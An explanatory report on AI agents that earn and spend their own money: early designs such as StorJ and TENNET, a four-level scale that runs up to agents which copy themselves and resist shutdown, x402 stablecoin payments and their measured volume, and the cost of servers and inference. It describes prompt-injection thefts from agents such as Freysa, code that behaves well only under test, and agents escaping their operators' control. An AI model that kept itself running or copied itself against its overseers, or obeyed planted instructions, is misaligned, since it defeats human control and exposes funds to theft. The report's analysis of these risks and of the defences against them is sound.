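# AI agents that pay for their own computing: paid work, spam, botnets, and the effects on markets, security and law

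## What a self-funding agent is and where the idea came from

A self-funding agent is an AI system that earns money, through paid work or crime, and spends it on the servers and model access it needs to keep running, without a person directing it. Bitcoin users described such programs in 2011, soon after bitcoin gave software a form of money that needs no bank account. For more than a decade, the idea appeared mostly in essays, talks and student prototypes. Language models have since removed one of the main obstacles, and *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully independent version as a near-term possibility.

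An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Each step requires inference, which means running the trained model to get output. Companies that sell inference usually bill by the amount of text processed, so an agent runs up costs even while deciding what to do next. The software that calls the model and stores files also needs a computer to run on, usually a server, or a share of one, rented over the internet by the hour or month.

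A wallet is the set of cryptographic keys that controls a sum of digital money. Whoever holds the keys can spend the money, and the network does not check whether the holder is a person. Bitcoin is the oldest money of this kind, but its price swings widely. A stablecoin is a token, usually issued by a company, that is meant to match the value of a currency such as the dollar.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, defines an "autonomous financial agent" as software built on language models that keeps assets or payment credentials over time, plans and makes transactions without human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges. The definition excludes fixed-rule trading bots and tools that wait for a person to confirm. It does not require the agent to pay for its own servers, so a shopping agent with access to its owner's payment account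 could meet it without being self-funding.

### Who is in charge

An operated agent has an identifiable person or company behind it who benefits from it and can switch it off. An ownerless agent is one that somebody released on purpose to run with nobody in charge. A rogue agent runs outside the control of the people meant to control it. All three may run the same code, but the motive, legal position and available remedy differ.

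An agent's operator normally wants profit, and a court can order that person to pay for damage or to stop. If an agent has no owner, a court may still find somebody to blame for releasing it, but that person can no longer recall it, so any remedy has to work through the agent's money, its hosts or its model provider. The motive for releasing such an agent is also harder to influence. Qu and colleagues expect some developers to do it as an open-ended experiment, and compare this with the early days of Bitcoin and of the free-software project GNU. A rogue agent may be one that nobody intended to create. Its developers then have good reason to help stop it, and the legal argument is more likely to be about their carelessness than their intent.

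How the money flows says a good deal about which kind of agent one is looking at. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that makes copies of itself:

- All copies use one shared wallet that the developer set up. The developer takes the profit, and can starve the copies by withdrawing the funds.
- Each copy has an independent wallet and keeps everything it earns. The developer has neither income nor control.
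- Each copy keeps a private wallet for its own running costs and, once the balance passes a threshold, sends part of the surplus to a second wallet that it shares with the developer.

They expect the shared and two-wallet arrangements to come first, because both reward the developer. The two-wallet version doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between operated and ownerless agents, since somebody profits from the program but can't cut off its funds. An operated agent can also end up without an operator. If the operator dies or loses interest, an agent that pays its own bills can carry on.

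### StorJ

The Bitcoin Wiki page *Agent* traces the idea to a 2011 forum post by the user julz. Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, elaborated on it in the same discussion. His resulting essay, *StorJ* (2011), is still the clearest account of how such a program might work.

Maxwell's proposal begins with a simple file-hosting site. A user who wants to share a file sends enough bitcoin to cover at least 24 hours of storage and one download. The site deducts from this balance for each further day of storage and each byte transferred. It stops serving the file when the balance goes negative, and deletes the file if the balance stays negative too long. Anyone may pay to keep a file online. Maxwell picked this business because a well-built file-hosting site needs no maintenance and always has customers.

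Some hosting companies already accepted bitcoin and took orders electronically, so the program could use its revenue to rent a second server and install a copy of itself there. If that copy did well, it could pay for further copies. Each would set prices according to its own costs, so some would be more competitive than others.

Maxwell wrote that StorJ could not find new hosts on its own "due to a lack of sufficiently powerful AI", and proposed that it buy the knowledge from people. When ready to expand, the program would publish a request for a script that could install it at a new host, along with everything it needed to know to keep running there. The bidder would put up more than the full cost of starting the new copy. StorJ could not recognise a bad offer, so the contract had to make cheating unprofitable.

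The new copy, which Maxwell called a child, then went through a trial period:

1. The parent pays the new host only the minimum and runs a battery of tests.
2. If the child passes, the parent sends it customers, at first relaying their traffic so as to observe how the child behaves, and later directing them to it outright.
3. The child pays the parent a share of its profits.
4. If the child stops paying, or customers complain, the parent shuts it down and keeps the funds.
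5. If the child proves itself, the parent repays the bidder with interest, keeps some of the money, and gives the child control of itself.

A bidder could also offer changed application code. The parent would test it in simulation, although Maxwell admitted that code might detect the simulation and behave well only there. The parent had little to lose from one bad child. Over time, useful changes would spread through the copies that earned the most, even though no copy could improve itself directly. If a host altered its systems in a way the program could not handle, it would move its data and wallet to hosts where earlier children had lasted a long time, and let the old server lapse. Maxwell even imagined StorJ ordering incorporation paperwork through web forms so that it could own its assets legally. The law professor Shawn Bayern later worked out how this could be done through a company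 without human owners.

StorJ was only a design. The essay contains no prices or estimate of demand, and the design's safeguards rest on reasoning about incentives that nobody had tested. The developer Jeff Garzik reposted the essay in January 2013. Garzik (2013), in *StorJ, and Bitcoin autonomous agents*, called StorJ a theoretically possible design for a "narrow-AI autonomous agent" and compared it to the novel *Daemon*, which is about a program that outlives its creator. The storage project that later took the name Storj is unrelated.

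### Hearn, Buterin and the company without managers

Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer and former Google engineer, brought the idea to a wider public. Duivestein (2014), in *THE FUTURE OF MONEY*, dates his talk on machines as economic agents to 23 August 2013, at the Turing Festival in Edinburgh. Hearn's best-known example was a driverless taxi that owns itself, which he described as a thought experiment in the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?* The taxi would bid for passengers on an open market and pay for its own fuel, insurance and repairs. It would hire programmers to improve its software and test the new version on half of its pick-ups. Cars with surplus earnings could pool them to order another car from a factory. The new car would give them part of its profits until it had repaid this "birth loan". A car that could no longer buy fuel would go bankrupt and be scrapped.

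Hearn's idea did not depend on advanced AI. He thought self-owned cars would be cheap because their programmers could limit them to a slim profit. David Bailey, a car-industry specialist at Aston Business School, told the BBC that he could not see it happening, because operators of large fleets would buy more cheaply and out-compete single self-owned cars. His objection also applies to software, since a company that runs thousands of agents can negotiate lower prices for servers and inference than a lone agent can. An agent able to fund itself might therefore still lose to a company-run agent doing the same work.

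That same summer, a small group of cryptocurrency enthusiasts was discussing what Stan Larimer called a decentralized autonomous company (DAC), as one participant recalls in IOG's *Some History, Some Musings and My Take on the DAO*. Vitalik Buterin, later a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, developed the idea most fully. Industry had automated manual workers and left the managers in place, and in *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation*, Buterin (2013) asked whether code could replace the managers instead. The company's mission would be written into the code, which would earn revenue, pay people for specialised tasks and find its own hardware.

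Buterin took more seriously than Maxwell the problem that code runs on somebody's machine, and the machine's owner can shut the code down or change it to send him all the money. He proposed splitting the wallet's secret key among many computers so that, for instance, any 501 out of 1,000 could approve a payment but no smaller group could. The computing work grows roughly with the cube of the number of computers, from about a thousand steps with 10 of them to a billion with 1,000, which Buterin considered about the practical limit, so only the core of the company's decisions could run this way. An attacker could also pose as several thousand computers, join the network and empty the wallet, so each participant might have to show that it held a large sum, say 100 bitcoins.

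*Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2* (Buterin, 2013) dealt with how such a program would interact with the outside world. In theory, an economic agent needs only to be able to think and hold capital, as long as it earns fast enough to cover its own needs. Programs could use a growing number of online services directly, and bitcoin added one for money. But a program would also have to find out about new services and cope when old ones changed or closed, and Buterin's only answer was to rely on people.

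### TENNET

Between April and June 2016, three bachelor students at Delft University of Technology tried to build such a program and described the result in *Autonomous Self-replicating Code* (Bakker, v.d. Berg and Boodt, 2016). The project was for Tribler, an anonymous file-sharing program developed at the university. Tribler depends on "exit nodes", servers that link its anonymous users to the ordinary file-sharing network and so attract copyright complaints. The students' program, TENNET, was to run an exit node, earn credit for the data it uploaded, sell the credit for bitcoin, and spend the bitcoin on another server for a copy of itself.

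The part of TENNET that bought servers was the most developed. The students found no host that both accepted bitcoin and let programs place orders directly, so TENNET used a web browser to order through the websites of five companies, as a customer would. It also kept a weight for each host, which it raised after a purchase there and passed on to its copies. Each host started with a 20% chance of being chosen, and one purchase raised that host's chance to about 24%. Successive copies would therefore come to favour hosts where servers survived. The first prototype started with money in its wallet and was built to buy a server and install itself there with a new wallet.

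The students ran exit nodes on rented machines and found that a host's advertised terms predicted little about how it would act. One company let a test server use six times its data allowance, by which point the server was carrying about a sixtieth of all Tribler's exit traffic. Another shut down a server within a day over copyright, after about 150 gigabytes of traffic. A third blocked the students' internet address for suspected fraud.

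The second prototype was supposed to pass money from copy to copy without human help. The trial funds arrived late, a change to one host's website broke the ordering script, and after repairing it the students had no time for a large test. The third prototype would have added income, but it needed a marketplace that another student group had not finished. Even with the marketplace, the income would have been artificial, because the upload credit had no proven value and a second program would have bought it automatically. Bakker and colleagues called the system very unreliable and a proof of concept. TENNET had automated the purchase of a server, but it never found a customer. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a later Delft system that also follows fixed rules and was tested on replicas of a payment network and a server market.

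### What language models added

A redesigned order page could stop TENNET because the program did not understand what an order page is for. The Bitcoin Wiki had described agents in general as "merely dumb programs" that could not make fine judgements about whom to trust and were easy to cheat. Maxwell's deposits and trial periods were substitutes for such judgement.

*DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (Buterin, 2014) had described more capable versions. The simplest self-copying hosting business rents from a fixed list of companies. A better one can work out how to rent from any company, given a link to its website, and can find more companies with a search engine. The next upgrades its own software, and the one after that discovers and enters new industries. TENNET belongs at the simplest level. An agent built on a language model can attempt the second level without special preparation, since it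 can read a page it has not seen before and write the installation script that Maxwell meant to buy. Qu and colleagues note that users of recent agent systems may give only a goal, such as "make money", and let the agent decide how to pursue it.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "intelligence autonomy", the ability to act on perception and learning instead of fixed rules, from "execution autonomy", resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Modern agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but may have no execution autonomy, because whoever administers the servers can turn them off. A wallet automates an agent's payments but doesn't change either kind of autonomy. StorJ was close to the opposite of a modern agent, a program with almost no intelligence that was designed above all to keep itself running.

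The new ability also brings problems that Maxwell did not have to consider. StorJ's expenses were disk space and data transfer, which customers paid for in advance. An agent that uses a language model pays for inference every time it weighs an offer, including the offers it turns down. Qu and colleagues point out that small mistakes early in a long task can affect everything that follows. What an agent reads can also mislead it, whereas a fixed-rule program might lose money on a bad contract but could not be persuaded to empty its wallet. Allen and colleagues describe experiments in which small corruptions of an agent's stored memory led to unauthorised payments.

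### Four properties and four levels

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. Four properties make the definition more precise. Operational independence means the system performs tasks without a person watching in real time. Resource autonomy means it obtains and spends enough money, computing power or services to keep running without a fixed sponsor. Persistence means it can move or copy itself between machines, so no single party can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

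The four levels add these properties one after another.

| Level | What the agent can do | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with accounts, computing and money from a sponsor | The sponsor ends the process or revokes its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds and spends its own money, and expects to cover its costs | The host closes the server or account it depends on, whatever its balance |
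| 3. Replication-persistent | Rents new servers, transfers its keys and memory, and resumes there | Takedowns outpace new copies |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revises its own strategies, tools and code, tests the changes and reverses bad ones | No single administrator can |

An agent reaches Level 2 when E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is its expected revenue over a chosen period and C is the cost of inference, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts over the same period. A self-funding agent is one at Level 2 or above. Because the condition concerns averages, an agent with small reserves can meet it and still run out of money in a bad month. Level 3 requires that new working copies of the agent appear faster than hosts and authorities remove old ones.

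Ordinary agents today are at Level 1, including those that hold a wallet but depend on somebody else's account for their model. StorJ would have reached Level 3 if anyone had built it as described, and the code it bought from people would have given it a small part of Level 4. The levels describe only the route to independence through paying customers, so TENNET fits them badly. It had much of the copying machinery of Level 3 without the income of Level 2. Computer viruses, which Buterin gave as an existing example of an autonomous agent, also copy themselves without earning anything.

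Several projects have some of the properties of a self-funding agent. Truth Terminal is a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, Spore.fun lets agents reproduce and compete, and Conway's Automaton is meant to cover its own costs. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues judged that most such systems relied on a single source of income, typically issuing joke cryptocurrencies known as meme coins, and that there was little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions. But they argued that an agent need not be good at everything, since a profit in one narrow trade, or during some periods, would be enough. This is a fair argument that self-funding agents are possible, but it doesn't indicate how many there would be or how long each would last.

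The scale also doesn't specify who controls the agent. A company may own a Level 2 agent and collect the surplus, while a rogue agent may still be at Level 1, running on its developer's account. Every agent above Level 1 faces the same practical tasks. It must be able to pay, which requires money that a program can control and sellers who accept it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (2025) cites x402, a standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, as one sign that such sellers are appearing. The agent must also obtain computing power, both a server and access to a model, and earn at least what these cost. Finally, it must survive shutdown by a host enforcing its rules, by a model provider or by the police, which for one of TENNET's test servers meant lasting longer than a day.

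## How software holds and spends money

A bank account is a contract in which the bank owes the customer the balance and the customer accepts the bank's terms. The customer therefore has to be able to own property and be sued, which limits accounts to people and companies and excludes programs. Money-laundering law also requires banks to check who their customers are. An agent can use a bank account if a person gives it access, but the account and the money in it still belong to that person.

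A program can create a cryptocurrency wallet in a fraction of a second, without registering as a customer, filling in a form or telling anyone. It first generates a private key, which for Bitcoin and Ethereum is a random 256-bit number that nobody could feasibly guess. From the private key it computes a public key, and from the public key an address to which anybody can send money. Reversing the calculation is infeasible, so the holder can publish the address without revealing the private key. To spend money, the holder uses the private key to sign a message that names an amount and a recipient. The network's computers then check that the signature matches the address and that the address holds enough money.

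If an agent's key is stored in a file on a rented server, the server's administrator can copy it and sign payments that the network will accept. A wallet company can instead hold the key and sign on request, but it can then also refuse to sign. The issuer of a stablecoin can usually freeze the tokens at an address. This matters because agents' payments depend heavily on one token. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, a report for the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs, found that 99.6% of the money sent through x402 was in USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by Circle.

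### One x402 payment

The name x402 comes from a status code, one of the numbers with which a web server reports the result of a request. Code 404 means "not found". The 1997 version of the web's basic protocol, HTTP, set aside code 402 for "Payment Required", but no payment system existed that could handle charges for single pages, as FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) recounts. The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase put the code to use in May 2025. A typical purchase has six steps:

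1. The agent requests something from a paid service, such as a news search, much as a browser requests a page.
2. The server answers with code 402, a price, the address to pay and the tokens it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet software signs an authorisation for a transfer of that amount to that address. The authorisation expires after a set time and contains a random number that prevents anyone from using it twice. No money has moved yet.
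4. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
5. A facilitator, a company that handles payments for the seller, checks the authorisation, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
6. Once the facilitator has confirmed the transfer, the server delivers the search results.

The facilitator can't raise the amount or redirect the money, because any change would invalidate the signature. The agent can hold only USDC, because it doesn't need a second currency for network fees. The exchange takes about a second, according to the data company Bitquery in *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). Some transfers fail at the fifth step. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026), a study of the protocol's risks, found that about 2% of x402 transactions on the Base blockchain were reverted, so a server that delivers before confirmation will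 sometimes not be paid.

The buyer also takes a risk, because the blockchain records that money moved but not whether the search results arrived or were any good. Escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the money until the sale is complete, can reduce this risk. Bitquery examined a merchant checkout on Base that works this way and found 168,506 authorised purchases in August 2026, of which 70 ended in a refund. But this checkout is a separate contract, and an ordinary x402 payment goes straight to the seller.

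Cards are poorly suited to such small payments. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain-security company, puts the minimum card fee at about 30 cents, while Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports that more than 87% of x402 payments on Base were for less than 10 cents. Stablecoin transfers also carry a fee. Bitquery estimated that the network fee on Base was about a fifth of the median payment of 0.6 cents. Facilitators currently absorb this cost. If they stopped, the fees would add up for an agent that buys thousands of small services.

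Facilitators can also block an agent's payments. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* found that Coinbase handled about 77 million payments, worth $26.9 million, in the last months of 2025, far more than any other facilitator, and that more than 93% of servers used only one facilitator. A facilitator could therefore cut an address off from many sellers by refusing to process its payments. But an agent doesn't have to register with a facilitator, because the seller chooses one. With a key and a few dollars in USDC, the agent can buy from any x402 seller that requires nothing else, without opening an account or waiting for a person's approval.

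### Wallets that keep an owner in charge

Most companies that sell payment tools for agents assume there is a customer who wants to limit what the agent does. The simplest limit is an allowance. Grigera Naón describes the usual practice, in which a developer puts USDC in the agent's wallet and the agent spends it without asking about each purchase. If something goes wrong, the developer loses at most the balance.

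Commercial products also let agents spend money. Developers on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, choose a wallet from Coinbase or the payment company Stripe and put USDC in it. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reports that AWS has added limits on budget and time. Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company that helped to develop x402, introduced "virtual wallets" with spending caps in August 2026. Coinbase for Agents, from June 2026, also leaves an owner in charge. OpenAI's wallet for ChatGPT, from November 2026, uses payment cards. A card issuer needs a person or company to bill, and that customer, unlike the sender of a stablecoin, can normally dispute a charge.

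Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, deals more with permission than with moving money. It is built on the "mandate", a statement signed with the user's cryptographic key. A user who is present signs a mandate for specific goods at a specific price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs the conditions in advance, for instance two concert tickets for no more than $200 once sales open. The merchant can check the signature before accepting the order, and both sides have evidence if they later disagree about what the user authorised. Payment can be by card or stablecoin, and Google has built x402 into the protocol.

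An ownerless agent could make little use of most of these. The Cloudflare and AWS products require a customer with an account, Coinbase is a regulated exchange that identifies its customers, and a card has to be in somebody's name. An agent that once had an owner could keep using such an account until the card expired or the company noticed. AP2 is less clear-cut because a program can create a key and sign its own mandates, but a merchant or card network that wants proof of a real user behind the key would not accept them. The agent's dependable option is to use its own key and buy from sellers that accept x402 or direct transfers.

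That restricts what it can buy. It can't buy from a seller that takes only cards unless someone with a card agrees to act as a go-between, and exchanges normally check a customer's identity before turning stablecoins into dollars. The company without human owners that Bayern described could get around these limits because a company can hold an account, but it would still have to satisfy a bank that asks which people are behind it.

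### How much agents spend

Each x402 payment leaves a public record, so anyone with the right software can count them. The best-known count is in *North America: Inside the Growth of Agentic Commerce*, a report by the blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis. *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) dates the report to 14 October 2026 and gives its count for Base as about 138.5 million payments, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. FintecDaily puts the report's total for all networks at more than 165 million payments, worth over $50 million. Hodge's count for TRM Labs, which covers the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains, is 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million.

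*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed academic count. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives a figure based on adjusted raw data, and OpenZeppelin quotes another from the research firm Keyrock. The average payment is the total value divided by the number of payments.

| Count | Networks and period | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
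| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana, same period | 49.5 million | $9.0 million | 18 cents |
| Hodge, for TRM Labs | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Chainalysis, via FintecDaily | All x402 networks, to September 2026 | over 165 million | over $50 million | about 30 cents |
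| Keyrock, via OpenZeppelin | Blockchain payments by agents, May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
| Visa, adjusted | x402, from May 2025 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |

A typical payment is much smaller than these averages, because a few large payments make up most of the value. FintecDaily reports that by early 2026, payments of more than a dollar made up 95% of the value.

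The totals of 138 million and 198.9 million differ mainly in coverage. Ling and colleagues' total for Base is close to Chainalysis's, and adding Solana brings it to 186 million. That leaves about 13 million of Hodge's payments for Polygon and the summer of 2026, which Ling and colleagues' count does not include. This remainder looks too small, because Bitquery counted 17.8 million payments on Base and Polygon in August alone. Some of those may be unrelated to x402, since other services use the same type of signed authorisation. The other counts may also miss recent traffic, because they rely partly on known facilitator addresses, which go out of date. The one address publicly labelled as Coinbase's x402 facilitator handled no payments on Base in the 58 days that Bitquery could examine. Twenty other wallets, all funded from the same source, handled nine in ten payments.

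Bitquery's headline figure of $2.6 billion for August includes every payment made with a signed authorisation, and 88% of the money went through a single contract that moves USDC from one blockchain to another. Ling and colleagues counted all such authorisations on Base and found 140 million payments worth $772 million. When they kept only those submitted by a known x402 facilitator, the number of payments fell by less than 3%, but their total value fell by 94%.

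#### Who counts as an agent

None of these totals is a count of AI agents. Chainalysis studied x402 because the protocol was designed for agents, and it treated use of x402 as the sign of an agent. Its earlier report, from June, counted wallets "interacting with" x402, according to crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. But anyone can write a ten-line script that makes x402 payments, and the blockchain record will look the same as an agent's. Much of the early traffic came from people buying PING, a meme coin they could get only by paying through x402.

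Hodge tried to separate agents' payments from the rest in two stages. The first removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This cut the total by about half, leaving $25.62 million that might be real commerce. The second stage applied a loose test and a strict one to the remaining payers. A payer passed the loose test if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. To pass the strict test, it also had to keep this up for months and either appear in a public register of agents or pay more than one seller. Payers that passed the loose test accounted for 7.5% of the $25.62 million (about $1.9 million), and those that passed the strict test accounted for 0.6% (about $154,000).

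The requirement that amounts vary is the weak point. Hodge assumes that an agent shops around while a script pays the same price repeatedly, and admits that this may miss agents with a single purpose. Ling and colleagues assume instead that an agent using a service priced at a tenth of a cent per call will normally send thousands of identical payments. If they are right, Hodge's figures are too low, perhaps by a lot.

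Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether the money ever reached anybody else, which blockchain records can show more clearly. They traced where each wallet's funds came from and where the recipient sent them next, and grouped wallets with a common source. On Base, 21% of payments were fictitious: a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. The remaining 15% went to a party with no visible link to the payer. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves 27 million times and then all stopped within two seconds of each other. An operator called lnpay spread money over 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to one address, and 98% of that money went back to the wallet that had funded the 337.

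Some of the linked payments could be a wallet company's internal bookkeeping for real customers, so the researchers give a range for genuine business. At most $20.3 million of the $44.1 million was independent spending, and $187,861 demonstrably reached a seller listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. The lower figure is close to the result of Hodge's strict test, but the two measure different things, and the resemblance may be a coincidence. Both make it hard to believe that agents had spent tens of millions of dollars through x402 by mid-2026. It also costs little to generate a large number of payments. Ling and colleagues put the network fees for all 136.7 million at about $356,000, which the facilitators paid.

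Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis, told Fortune that growth was likely to be exponential. The number of payments doesn't show this so far. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* recorded about 91.5 million payments on Base in the last months of 2025, two-thirds of the total Ling and colleagues reached the following June. Other evidence fits Jardine's forecast better. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, and around 90% of active wallets received another deposit within 30 days. Support from large companies has also grown. The foundation that looks after x402 started in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Google.

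FintecDaily reports that inference was the largest category of purchase in the Chainalysis data, followed by data and search services. A self-funding agent would need to buy these things, but the figures do not show where the money came from. Grigera Naón takes the repeated deposits as a sign that developers are paying for continuing work, which would make these operated agents on an allowance. Very few agents could currently support themselves by selling through x402. Bitquery found that the median seller on Base took in $2.50 in August 2026, and that about 1,300 of the 80,642 sellers active in July received at least ten payments that month.

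### Talking an agent out of its money

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. An attacker can therefore put text that looks like an instruction in a web page, an email or a product description that an agent will read. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the model mistakes the text for a real instruction, the wallet software puts a valid signature on a transfer to the attacker, who never needs the key. An agent that shops through x402 reads messages from strangers all the time, starting with the reply that gives the price and the recipient.

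The makers of an agent called Freysa built a contest around this weakness in November 2024. They gave Freysa control of a wallet and told it never to send the money to anyone. Players paid a rising fee for each message they sent, and most of the fees went into the prize. After 481 failed attempts, a player persuaded the model that its function for paying money out was meant for receiving it, and Freysa sent that player about $47,000.

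A theft in March 2025 used a different method. AIXBT, an agent with its own wallet, posted about cryptocurrencies on the social network X. An attacker got into its operators' dashboard and queued two messages, and the agent sent away 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. Its developer said that nobody had manipulated the model itself. The agent had followed orders that appeared to come from its operators. Hodge estimates that all the agents identifiable on x402 in 2026 together moved between $5,000 and $11,000 a month, so this one theft was worth at least nine months of their spending.

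Better models may be harder to manipulate, but it is safer to assume that the model will sometimes fail. The more reliable defences are in ordinary code between the model and the key. This code can refuse any payment above a set amount, or to an address that isn't on an approved list, regardless of the model's output. It can also hold large payments until a person approves them. Another precaution is to divide the work, so that the model that reads web pages cannot pay and can only pass a request to a separate program. If all of this fails, an allowance limits the damage. AP2's mandates help against planted text meant to make an agent buy something its user never asked for, though an attacker could still steer the agent to a dishonest seller within the user's conditions.

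Banks' usual fraud controls are less help. Hodge points out that agents' payments are too small to trigger alarms based on value and too numerous for alarms based on frequency to work, and that no person reviews them. A thief who took a few cents at a time from many agents might go unnoticed for a long time.

An ownerless agent could use some of these defences, such as a spending cap or a list of approved addresses, because they are only code. But it has nobody to approve large payments, and an approved list would soon hinder it because it has to find new hosts and sellers by itself. If the agent can edit the list, planted text may cause it to do so. An ownerless agent that loses its balance can't pay its next server bill, whereas an operated agent can get more money from its owner, who can also go to the police or ask the stablecoin's issuer to freeze the stolen tokens.

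## How an agent buys servers and access to a model

A self-funding agent mainly needs to buy a machine to run its program and inference, which is the use of a model. At each step, the program sends the model text containing the agent's instructions and recent events, receives the next action in reply, carries it out and sends back the result. The program and the model usually run on machines that belong to different companies, so an agent can lose access to one without losing the other.

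The program needs little computing power. Since 1 October 2026, the cloud company Nebius has charged 1.5 cents an hour for a processor core and 0.45 cents an hour for a gigabyte of memory, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* (2026). A machine with two cores and four gigabytes, enough for a simple agent program, therefore costs about 5 cents an hour, or $35 a month. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay on agents that copy themselves, notes that some hosts, such as Oracle and Render, offer small machines for free. An agent that breaks into other people's machines also pays no rent.

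Inference usually costs more than the server. Companies price it by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Inferse's *Open-Weight Models in 2026* lists prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. In October, a million tokens of input cost 10 cents with Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 14 cents with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. Output is billed separately, normally at a higher rate. Suppose an agent calls MiMo-V2.5 a thousand times a day. It sends 50,000 tokens each time, because the program resends the instructions and recent history at every step. The input alone would cost $7 a day, or $210 a month, six times as much as the server.

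Qu and colleagues cite a price of about a dollar an hour for MiniMax's M2.5 model in some configurations, or about $730 a month for an agent that runs continuously. They also note that OpenRouter and a similar service, AI/ML API, accept cryptocurrency.

### Renting a model or running one

The strongest models are available only from their developers and the companies those developers work with. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models on coding, science, office work and general knowledge, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first in October with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Anthropic and OpenAI made all of the top five. If both companies refused an agent's requests, the agent would have to use a weaker model. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, though its developer had not yet released the weights.

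An open-weight model is harder to take away. Several companies may host the same one, so an agent that loses its account with one company can buy from another. It can also download the model's files and run them on rented graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. No model company can then refuse its requests or monitor them for misuse, though the owner of the processors can still switch them off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) adds that whoever runs an open-weight model can cheaply remove its trained refusals.

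The main hardware requirement is memory. A model consists of numbers called parameters, or weights, which normally all have to fit in the processors' memory at once. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-4.7 as having 358 billion parameters, which take up 358 gigabytes at one byte each, a common compressed format. In October, a later version, GLM-5.3, was among the leading models with released files.

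Nvidia's H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory. Five H100s could hold GLM-4.7 but would leave little room for the text it was processing, so a machine with eight is a more realistic choice. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the transaction price for one H100 was $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53. Nebius charges $4.50. Eight H100s therefore cost between $22 and $36 an hour, or $16,000 to $26,000 a month. An older Kimi model, K2, has a trillion parameters and would not fit on eight H100s even in the compressed format.

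An agent can sometimes find a bargain. On 3 December the *Cloud GPU Rental Live* price index listed an AMD processor with 192 gigabytes of memory for 50 cents an hour on RunPod's community marketplace. Eight at that price would cost $4 an hour, but the offer was for a single processor, and an agent couldn't count on finding eight together.

Small models are much cheaper to run. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B has 15 billion parameters and fits on one processor. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* shows single processors with at least 80 gigabytes of memory renting from 24 cents an hour in November, or $175 a month. But Artificial Analysis gives the model a score of 11, about a fifth of Claude Opus 5.5's. An agent that earns its income from long, varied tasks would probably struggle with a model this weak.

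| Arrangement | Approximate price | Who can cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own closed model | Varies by model, charged per token | The developer |
| Open-weight model from a hosting company | 10 to 14 cents per million input tokens for the two examples above, plus output | Each hosting company, for its own service only |
| Small open-weight model on one rented processor | From $175 a month | The owner of the processor |
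| Large open-weight model on eight rented H100s | $16,000 to $26,000 a month | The owner of the processors |

Hosting companies can sell inference cheaply because they share each processor among many customers. A lone agent that rented its own processors would leave them idle while it waited for a web page to load or a customer to reply. Renting eight H100s for an hour costs $22, which would buy 157 million input tokens at MiMo-V2.5's price. Few agents could read that much in an hour. A large group of copies sharing the same processors would come closer to justifying the rent.

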